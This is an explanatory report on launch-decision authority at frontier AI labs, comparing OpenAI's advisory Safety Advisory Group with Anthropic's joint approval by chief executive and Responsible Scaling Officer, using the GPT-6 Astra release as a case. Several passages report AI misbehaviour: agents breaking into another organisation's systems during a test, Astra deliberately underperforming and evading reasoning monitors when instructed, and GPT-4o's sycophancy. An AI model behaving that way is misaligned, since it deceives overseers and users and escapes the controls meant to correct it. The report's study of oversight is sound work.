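# Who can block an AI model launch: vetoes, escalation and tie-breaking in frontier labs and comparable institutions

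## The launch decision and the kinds of authority over it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Before releasing a new model to the public, a company's staff test it for dangerous abilities. Someone then makes the launch decision, or go/no-go, which is whether to release the model, release it with limits, delay it or withhold it. The people who assess the danger are often different from the person who decides, and sometimes another officer or a board can stop the launch or undo it afterwards. How a company divides these powers matters most when its safety staff want to delay a launch that the rest of the company supports.

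### Safety frameworks, thresholds and residual risk

Most of the rules on launch decisions sit in safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model abilities are dangerous and what the company must do before it continues development or release. The research organisation METR first proposed the idea in 2023, as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges. Anthropic adopted its first framework on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI's first followed on 18 December, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. The UK government early on described the core of the practice as setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each, and being ready to pause if those safeguards are missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development,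 a timetable for testing and some form of internal and external oversight among the policies' shared features. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but Californian and EU rules now give them a legal footing.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High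 model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

Safeguards seldom remove a risk entirely, so a launch decision is largely a decision about whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after a company applies them. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires staff to explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks staff have identified. Neither test sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so two careful people can read the same results and disagree about whether a model has passed.

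### From evaluation to release

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 followed the usual order of events. Specialist testing staff are responsible for the first step, evaluation. At OpenAI they run automated tests whose scores serve as a proxy for a dangerous ability. When they need firmer evidence, they add slower work, such as having human experts attack the model or outside laboratories run trials. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results.

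By 1 September the finding was firmer, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Such a finding is partly a judgement. OpenAI's staff weigh all the available evidence as well as the scores, and the company has at times treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was under it.

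The next step is the risk report. OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how severe harm could occur, which safeguards address each route to harm, how well they work and how much risk remains. Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's public models and some internal ones, and other staff criticise the draft. A new release does not by itself require a new Risk Report, but the company must publish a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

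Much of the practical work happens between the first alarming result and the launch decision. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It had already paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another organisation's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) gives that incident and the early evidence about Astra as the company's reasons for strengthening monitoring and containment throughout training. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

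The reports then go to reviewers, who make a recommendation. At OpenAI the reviewers are a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. At Anthropic the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the safety framework.

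OpenAI has only partly disclosed how closely it followed these steps for Astra. It has described the tests, the delay and the safeguards, and it wrote on 1 September that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient for release. It did not disclose what the SAG had recommended or who gave the final approval, either in that statement or in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day. The rules may also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework.

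### Release by degrees

A company can release a model to some people and not others, or with some abilities held back. The narrowest release is internal use by the company's own staff. A wider one includes trusted testers, usually outside organisations the company has vetted, and the widest is general access for paying customers or the public. Each stage can have its own safety conditions. In the October 2024 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic required intensive attack testing before general access to a model under its stricter safeguards, but accepted a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users.

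Astra went through all of these stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which Astra models had to pass before internal use. These test whether the model stays within its instructions and limits. Internal use was then restricted for a period before more staff could use the models as coding agents. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that, outside the company, a limited set of organisations in an OpenAI access programme got access first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. It also warned ordinary users that its monitoring might sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

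Because there are so many options between full release and no release, a dispute about safety often ends in conditions on the launch. The SAG is instructed to keep its proposals as targeted and as little disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, which also favors conditions. The range of options makes it harder to say who can block a launch, because a reviewer who can stop general access may have no say over internal use, where a model with Astra's abilities can already do damage. A company that sells access through its own servers can also withdraw a model later, but one that has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run it) cannot get them back.

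### Kinds of authority

A recommendation is advice that the decision-maker may reject. An override occurs when the decision-maker goes ahead against a safety recommendation or objection. A veto is the power to stop a launch that others want, without needing their agreement. Job titles and the word "approval" don't reliably show whether a reviewer has a veto or can only make recommendations. If the chief executive may launch the model despite the reviewer's objection, the reviewer can only recommend.

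A reversal occurs when a higher body undoes a lower body's decision. OpenAI's board, for instance, may reverse a decision by the company's leadership and order a different course. Boards with this power can in principle undo a refusal to launch as well as a decision to launch. An escalation path is the route by which an unresolved objection reaches someone with more authority, who may still reject it.

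A tie-breaking rule determines the outcome when those who must decide disagree. Inside the SAG, the chair makes any final decision that the group needs. A default rule determines whether a launch can go ahead while no decision has been made. The default can let advisers block a launch. If a company may not launch until its reviewers have reported, slow reviewers can delay a model indefinitely. OpenAI prevents this. Its leadership must still approve a launch, but it can decide without the SAG, which, in the framework's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

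### An invented dispute under four rules

Suppose a company plans to release a model on a Monday. Everyone agrees that the model has crossed the company's cybersecurity threshold. The main safeguard is a filter meant to block requests for help with attacks, and in the last week of testing the safety team got past it in 6 of 100 attempts. The safety team calls the safeguards inadequate and asks for three more weeks. The product team answers that account monitoring will catch most abusers, that customers have signed contracts, and that a competitor already sells a similarly capable model.

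If the safety team only advises, the chief executive can read both arguments and still launch on Monday. That is an override, and it breaks no rule. The team's influence then depends on how good its evidence is and on the consequences of an override for the chief executive, which will be minor if nobody outside the discussion hears of it. Chief executives do take advice, and this one might wait the three weeks, but the safety team cannot require it.

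If the head of safety has a veto, the model does not launch on Monday, even if the chief executive wants it to. The product team has to satisfy the head of safety, perhaps by offering the model first to fifty vetted security firms while engineers repair the filter. The same compromise was possible under the advisory rule, but the safety team would have had to ask for it. The veto does not supply the engineers needed for the repair, and it may last only a day if the chief executive can dismiss the head of safety on Tuesday and appoint someone more willing to launch.

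If a launch requires approval from both the chief executive and a safety officer, and only the chief executive approves, the officer's authority depends on the policy's rule for disagreement. If the default is no launch, each of them holds a veto. If a tie-breaking rule lets the chief executive prevail, the officer is only an adviser. If the policy sends the matter to the board, the board decides. If the policy has no rule for disagreement, an outsider cannot tell which of these arrangements the company has, and the chief executive and the officer may not know either until they disagree.

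Under the last arrangement, the chief executive decides alone and the board can reverse the decision. The model goes out on Monday and the safety team takes its objection to a board committee. The committee meets on Thursday, and the board orders the company to withdraw the model until the filter works. By then, customers and anyone who meant to misuse the model have had it for three days. If the company had published the weights, the order would have come too late to matter. The power to reverse also depends on what the board is told, because it has no reason to meet if it hears only that the launch went well. Requiring board approval before release avoids the delay, and Anthropic does this in one situation. When a major reason for proceeding is that other developers' models already pose similar risks, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors,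 must both approve the Risk Report. The product team's point about the competitor is an argument of this kind.

### Five questions for every institution

Real institutions mix these arrangements and use words such as "approve", "oversee" and "sign off" in different senses. We can compare institutions such as AI companies, hospital ethics boards and space agencies by asking the same five questions about each.

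1. Who decides? The answer should be a person or body that can say "go", and it may differ between internal use and general release.
2. Who can block? This covers anyone whose refusal stops a launch even when the decision-maker wants it, including people whose missing signature has that effect.
3. Who appoints the blocker, and who can dismiss them? A reviewer who owes the post to the decision-maker has reason to hesitate before using a veto. Where nobody can block, the same question applies to the advisers: OpenAI's leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair, for one-year terms in the members' case.
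4. What happens on disagreement? This takes in the escalation path, the tie-breaking rule and the default, and published policies are often thin here.
5. What does the institution record? A board can hardly reverse an override that it never hears about, and a later investigator needs to know who objected, on what grounds, and why the decision-maker went ahead.

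## OpenAI: an advisory group recommends and the chief executive decides

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, the SAG advises and the chief executive decides, but these rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the document after the Hugging Face incident and the first alarming results from Astra. As of early December 2026, no successor is publicly known. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release, but version 2 is still the best public guide to who decides.

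Version 2 also matters for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU rules, refers readers to Appendix B of version 2 for detail on how the company governs deployments. OpenAI (2026) wrote when announcing the new document that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

### From test results to a recommendation

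Version 2 of the framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers some changes that few people would call a launch, such as a powerful new agent for staff use only, a decision to let customers fine-tune an existing model, or a minor update that turns out to be far more capable than expected. In unclear cases, the SAG decides whether the framework covers a model. This is one of the few decisions on which the group has final authority, and it matters because a model outside the framework needs no SAG review.

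For a covered model, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached the relevant capability level. Staff should test a version close to the strongest an attacker could obtain, with refusals largely removed and the best available tools attached. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

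The SAG reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or needs deeper study first. The test scores inform this decision but do not determine it. In biology, for example, OpenAI ran four tests for the High level, and Astra passed the indicative threshold on three. The fourth test asks for corrections to faulty laboratory protocols. Astra scored about 45% on it, even with refusals counted as correct, compared with 54% for a strong human expert. OpenAI also suspected that two of the three passed tests had become too easy to be informative. It still treated Astra as High as a precaution.

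A model over a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which must cover the dangers from malicious users and from a misaligned model separately. A misaligned model causes harm by acting on its own against its developers' intentions. For malicious users, OpenAI accepts three kinds of argument. Staff can argue that the model will refuse to help and is hard to trick, that monitoring will catch abusers before they do too much damage, or that only trustworthy people will have access. One of these can be enough for a given route to harm. Staff must also choose how to measure each safeguard and what level of performance it must reach.

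The SAG then judges whether the safeguards are good enough for the proposed release. It considers the model's abilities, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already create. It can recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend improvements.

None of these three findings is a recommendation against releasing the model at all. If the SAG thought no available safeguard was adequate, it could keep asking for better ones, which in practice might amount to recommending against release. But the group's job, as written, is to find terms on which the launch can go ahead.

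### What leadership can do without the SAG

All three findings go to OpenAI Leadership, which makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. The board can reverse that decision. Version 2 does not limit whom the chief executive may designate to decide, so the delegate could be a head of safety or a head of product. Appendix B does not mention the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shares with Microsoft.

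This power fits awkwardly with the framework's main promise. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it makes the SAG responsible for assessing whether they do. Yet leadership "can approve or reject" what the SAG recommends. If the SAG found the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive still wanted to launch, the chief executive would have to conclude that they were sufficient in order to keep the promise. Version 2 does not require new evidence or a second opinion for that conclusion, so an override would look, on paper, like an ordinary finding that the model had passed.

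The "filibuster" clause, which lets leadership decide without the SAG, applies to routine launches as well as emergencies. It is defensible in an emergency, when a company may need to withdraw a model or cut off access within hours, but version 2 has a separate fast track for those cases, in which the SAG handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates with leadership.

The chair settles disagreements within the SAG, so the group could recommend a launch even if most members objected. Leadership appoints the chair and the members and decides whether to reappoint them when their terms end. Members therefore depend for their seats on the leaders they advise, though this does not show that they hold back. OpenAI says it keeps terms short to balance fresh perspectives with continuity. It also documents the SAG's reasoning internally, which makes a member's warning somewhat less likely to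 be forgotten.

The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore loosen the framework's requirements as well as apply them.

### The fixed limit in the 2023 version

The first version, from December 2023, which AGORA archives, involved much the same people. It already had a SAG, and the chief executive or a delegate made the decision by default, though the board could reverse it. The rule that the decision-maker had to apply differed more.

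In 2023 OpenAI committed to scoring each model low, medium, high or critical in every risk category, once before safeguards and once after. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if that score was high or lower. The chief executive had the final decision, but the policy did not allow the release of a model that scored high after safeguards. To launch one, the company would have had to revise the score, change the policy or openly break it.

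Version 2 dropped the low and medium levels and replaced the limit with a judgement of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Fortune (2025) reported this as a loosening because OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models with suitable precautions. This slightly overstates the contrast, because the old limit applied to the score after safeguards, so a model with dangerous underlying abilities could also qualify for release in 2023. OpenAI also had a technical reason for the change. It had been measuring safeguards by rerunning the ability tests on the protected model, and came to see this method as flawed. Account monitoring, for instance, can reduce the danger from a model without reducing its abilities.

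Fortune also highlighted a new provision on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are fairly demanding, but OpenAI again judges for itself whether they are met.

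Testing during training also became more discretionary. In 2023 OpenAI promised to evaluate a model at every doubling of effective computing power. Under version 2, it selects a checkpoint to test during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what counts as sufficiently minimising a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better organised, and better on misaligned models used inside the company. But it objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Where the required confidence is unstated, a cautious chief executive and an impatient one can reach opposite decisions while both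 complying with the policy.

### Astra, from first alarm to release

After the Hugging Face incident, and before its staff raised the alarm about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause included some of Astra's training, although Astra had no part in the incident. OpenAI said it needed to harden its training systems, so it was responding to an accident, not applying the Critical threshold.

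OpenAI disclosed on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and announced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

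On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

The threshold finding was well supported but open to argument. The browser attack took Astra 29 hours with no expert guidance beyond the goal, but the target turned out to lack some of the protections in the public version. When asked to adapt the attack to the official release, Astra succeeded after another 12 hours. Tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into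 any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. A sceptic could have used these results to argue that Astra was still only High. OpenAI took the more cautious view, which delayed parts of the work by several weeks.

Judging the safeguards was harder. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new ones that got the model to help with attacks, and staff added countermeasures. Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. Researchers told it to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert underperformance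 reliably. This is a problem for the whole decision chain, because the Capabilities Report depends on models performing as well as they can in tests.

OpenAI's evidence on the other side was that Astra seemed less inclined to misbehave. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst monitoring results came from tests in which researchers told the model to evade detection. When Astra attacked a decoy target as instructed, a monitor that could see both its actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. Version 2 leaves the decision-maker to judge questions such as whether this evidence shows that the risk is small enough.

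The system card gives the clearest public account of who made the decision. OpenAI wrote that the internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for public launch. The formal steps therefore seem to have happened in the prescribed order. OpenAI named no individual, so outsiders cannot tell whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, made the decision or delegated it. What the SAG recommended is also unclear. The wording suggests that the group supported the launch, but it would also fit a recommendation with conditions, or one that leadership partly rejected.

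### Whether OpenAI halted development

Under version 2 of the framework, if a model has Critical cyber ability, OpenAI should "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard, and its detailed lists of safeguards are for High models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it released Astra, which had reached Critical, without revising version 2.

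On a strict reading, OpenAI did not follow the instruction. It had no published Critical standard on 7 August or on the day of release, yet it continued some of Astra's training and evaluation throughout. It paused the work that fell short of its new controls, but the instruction makes no exception for work that meets them.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that the instruction requires it to specify a standard, not to publish one, and that the controls of early August can count as that standard. Once those controls existed, the condition for resuming development was met, and OpenAI held back the work that did not comply. The instruction also appears in a column headed "guidelines", and the sentence about updating the framework states an expectation, not a promise. It would be a weak defence that Astra was not formally Critical until 1 September, because OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework*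 describes treating models as over a threshold when staff cannot rule it out, and OpenAI tightened controls at once.

The looser reading fits the wording, but it makes the halt very easy to end, because OpenAI writes the Critical standard, decides whether it is strict enough and decides when work meets it. On 7 August the company could have satisfied the instruction within hours by adopting a list of controls. It did much more, and the delays were costly. But its response shows what management was willing to do in this case more than what the framework required. A published Critical standard would have let outsiders check which of those actions were required.

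### A default to stop during training

One of the rules OpenAI described in August works very differently from the launch process. Automated monitors check a model's activity during training and testing, and the system pages the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

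Here uncertainty leads to a stop, and staff can act without waiting for the chief executive. An engineer who wants the run to continue has to show that nothing is wrong. In the launch process, leadership can resolve the same sort of uncertainty in favour of release. The difference makes some sense, because pausing a training run for an afternoon is far less disruptive than delaying a product, and a committee could not meet in time to respond to a model in the middle of a breach.

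The rule has gaps. OpenAI wrote that it "expects" a pause, and it did not say what happens if the teams disagree or miss the deadline. It also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors flagging a concern, so a model might act for about an hour before anyone stops it. Most importantly, the default works only if there is an alert. According to Constantin, OpenAI admitted that no monitor had been watching the model that escaped in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. In tests, though, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers asked it to commit sabotage.

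By November OpenAI had made part of the response automatic. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the 18 November statement, described training environments with no internet connection and a system that stops the work if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. An automatic stop means nobody has to persuade others to act during an incident, but it applies only to events OpenAI has chosen in advance and does not help decide whether a finished model should go on sale.

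### Two earlier disputes over GPT-4o

Two episodes involving GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT, show other ways safety concerns can fail to stop a launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, five months after the first version of the framework. That July, the *Washington Post* reported that leaders had set the launch date before testing was complete and that staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into a single week. Invitations to a launch party had gone out before the testers knew whether the model was safe to release, and one person told the paper that "we basically failed at the process."

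OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, told the paper that the team had completed the work but that the compressed schedule was not the best way to do it. The system card, which OpenAI published in August, rated the model medium overall, within the limit for release. No public evidence shows that GPT-4o broke the framework's rule on scores or that the SAG opposed the launch. The complaint was that the schedule left too little time to find reasons to oppose it. Neither version of the framework sets a minimum testing period, so a chief executive who fixes the launch date can weaken the SAG's advice without rejecting it. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported a similar complaint, that testers had only days to assess newer models when they had previously had months. OpenAI replied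 that automation had made its testing more efficient.

In the second episode, staff raised a concern before release and OpenAI went ahead. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o in a way that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the company posted on 2 May, explains how the update passed review. It did well in the standard tests and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

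Those testers' unease was unlikely to affect the formal process. Version 2 of the framework, then ten days old, covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI had just removed persuasion from it. A flattering chatbot was not among the dangers for which the SAG recommends safeguards. The testers were advisers in a separate, less formal review, where they had only an impression to weigh against favourable numbers.

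OpenAI changed that review afterwards, promising to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as concerns that can block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer to try updates early. These promises significantly changed what counts as a reason to stop a launch. It is less clear that they changed who can stop one, because OpenAI did not identify anyone whose objection would be final.

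Astra models had to pass "blocking" alignment tests before internal use in 2026. These tests go a step further, since a failed test should stop the model without anyone having to object. Their blocking effect depends heavily on who, if anyone, can waive a failure, and OpenAI did not name anyone who could when it described Astra's internal deployment.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026, while OpenAI was still holding back work on Astra, a dispute arose over whether it had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses such models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, says the company divided the team's work on cyber threats, biological risks and loss of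 control over AI among other divisions. OpenAI disputes this account and says the team remains.

The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a company can keep a team and still move much of its work elsewhere. The public evidence does not show how many people moved or who now manages them. In May, OpenAI still listed a Head of Preparedness among the officers who could propose changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

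The team introduced the first framework in late 2023, as The Decoder noted, and under that version it ran the evaluations and reported the results to the SAG. Appendix B of version 2 assigns the team no task and divides the work among the SAG, the leader of the safety organisation, OpenAI Leadership and the board, so OpenAI could break up the team without violating the decision process. The SAG would still receive its two reports, but the staff who write them might work for managers with other priorities, and version 2 does not require those staff to be independent of the teams that build or sell the model.

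## Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO decide whether to launch a model. The company has no counterpart to OpenAI's SAG. Staff criticise the risk assessment, but no standing group votes on it or issues a recommendation. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December.

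### Approving a Risk Report

The staff who criticise the experts' draft look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment.

The draft and the comments go to Amodei and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that depend on it. They must then promptly send the report, their decision and the staff comments to the board and the LTBT. Directors and trustees can therefore read the objections, though usually only after the decision.

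### Launches between reports

Risk Reports appear every three to six months, not at each launch, so a model can launch between two of them. Each report describes the company's public models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says the August report, published on the 14th, had a coverage date of 15 July. A model released just after a coverage date could be in public use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. The separate analysis required for a significantly more capable model would come sooner, but Anthropic itself decides whether a model qualifies.

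For a model used only inside the company, Anthropic has up to 30 days to produce the separate analysis after it determines that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has analysed in public. The next Risk Report must then explain how the company decided to deploy the model internally and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

Approving a Risk Report therefore mostly means reviewing launches that have already happened. If the RSO refused to approve one, the public models it covered would stay in use until someone decided to withdraw them. The RSO can stop a new model through a separate duty to approve "relevant model development or deployment decisions". Version 3.4 does not define "relevant" or require written reasons, staff criticism or notice to the board for these approvals. It also does not mention the chief executive here, so on a literal reading the RSO has more power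 over a single launch than over a Risk Report. However, Anthropic may have meant to describe only the RSO's half of a joint decision.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the release process that Anthropic described to investors in October. Before each release, the Frontier Red Team analyses abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

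### If the two disagree

Version 3.4 has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Anthropic's changelog, which goes back to the first version in 2023, does not mention adding or removing one.

The most natural reading is that both must approve. The report goes to both for "final review and approval", so each would have a veto. The RSO's separate duty to approve launches supports this reading, since there is little reason to ask for an officer's approval if refusal would have no effect.

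The chief executive might still be able to get a launch approved over the RSO's objection. Version 3.4 describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff", and a chief executive can ordinarily instruct or replace staff. No clause protects an RSO who refuses to approve a launch. If Amodei could replace the RSO for refusing, the role would in effect be advisory.

A third possibility is that the dispute would go to the board, which has general authority over the company's management and already receives the papers. The policy has no escalation path for such a dispute, so the chief executive or the RSO would have to take it to the board, or the directors would have to step in. The RSO is also responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation" and could rule that a launch needs both approvals, though the chief executive could dispute that ruling too.

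The text is best read as requiring joint approval, but the outcome of a real dispute would depend heavily on who can remove the RSO. Sharma asks how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement, and who ensures that Anthropic has the required approvals before it proceeds.

### The holder of the post

Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer and another co-founder, who had held the post for a year. Kaplan is probably still in the post, but version 3.4 of the policy does not name the officer.

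The policy also does not state who appoints the RSO, how long the term lasts, who the RSO reports to, or who can dismiss them. A chief science officer would normally report to the chief executive. The policy does require that staff be able to take complaints about the RSO's conduct to a member of the board.

Both known RSOs also held senior technical jobs at Anthropic. They understood what they were approving, but because the company sells models, they also had reason to want the launches to go ahead. Kaplan has some protection as RSO because he is a co-founder. Anthropic's *S-1*, the filing for its stock market listing, set out a plan to give the seven co-founders joint control of 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Amodei would find it harder to dismiss a fellow founder than an ordinary employee. But a founder is not a disinterested reviewer, and a later RSO might not have the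 same standing.

### When rivals' risks help justify going ahead

The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve a Risk Report when marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in the decision to proceed, which gives each of them a veto. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger from other developers' models.

The argument deserves extra scrutiny because any company in a race can make it about its competitors. Anthropic must therefore also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in the report, explain how the comparison affected its conclusions, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

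These additions apply when Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies even partly on the marginal argument. The board and the trust have to approve only when the argument plays a major role. The policy does not specify who decides how large its role was, but presumably Amodei and the RSO do, at least at first. They could keep the decision to themselves by basing their case mainly on Anthropic's own safeguards. The board and the trust would see the report afterwards and could object, but the model might already be public.

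The rule also applies to Risk Reports, not to individual launches, so a launch between two reports could rest on the same argument with no report for the board and the trust to approve.

### External reviewers

Anthropic must commission a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The chief executive, the RSO, the board and the trust can each declare that the public version omits such information.

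A model meets the capability condition if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also consider the condition met if automated research appeared to be doubling the pace of AI progress. When it introduced version 3.0 in February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models did not yet require external review, although it was running pilots. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part is the threshold for automated research, any heavily redacted Risk Report on a model that meets it would now need an outside reviewer.

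The LTBT can also request a review, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic gave it both powers in April 2026. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may not have close personal ties to Anthropic's staff. Reviewers see the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with its main claims.

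The outside reviewers cannot block anything. Anthropic only has to send them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, so their comments may arrive after the decision. Anthropic hopes reviewers will finish before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. It might find a missing approval, but it does not judge whether the decisions were right.

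### From required safeguards to a weighing of benefits

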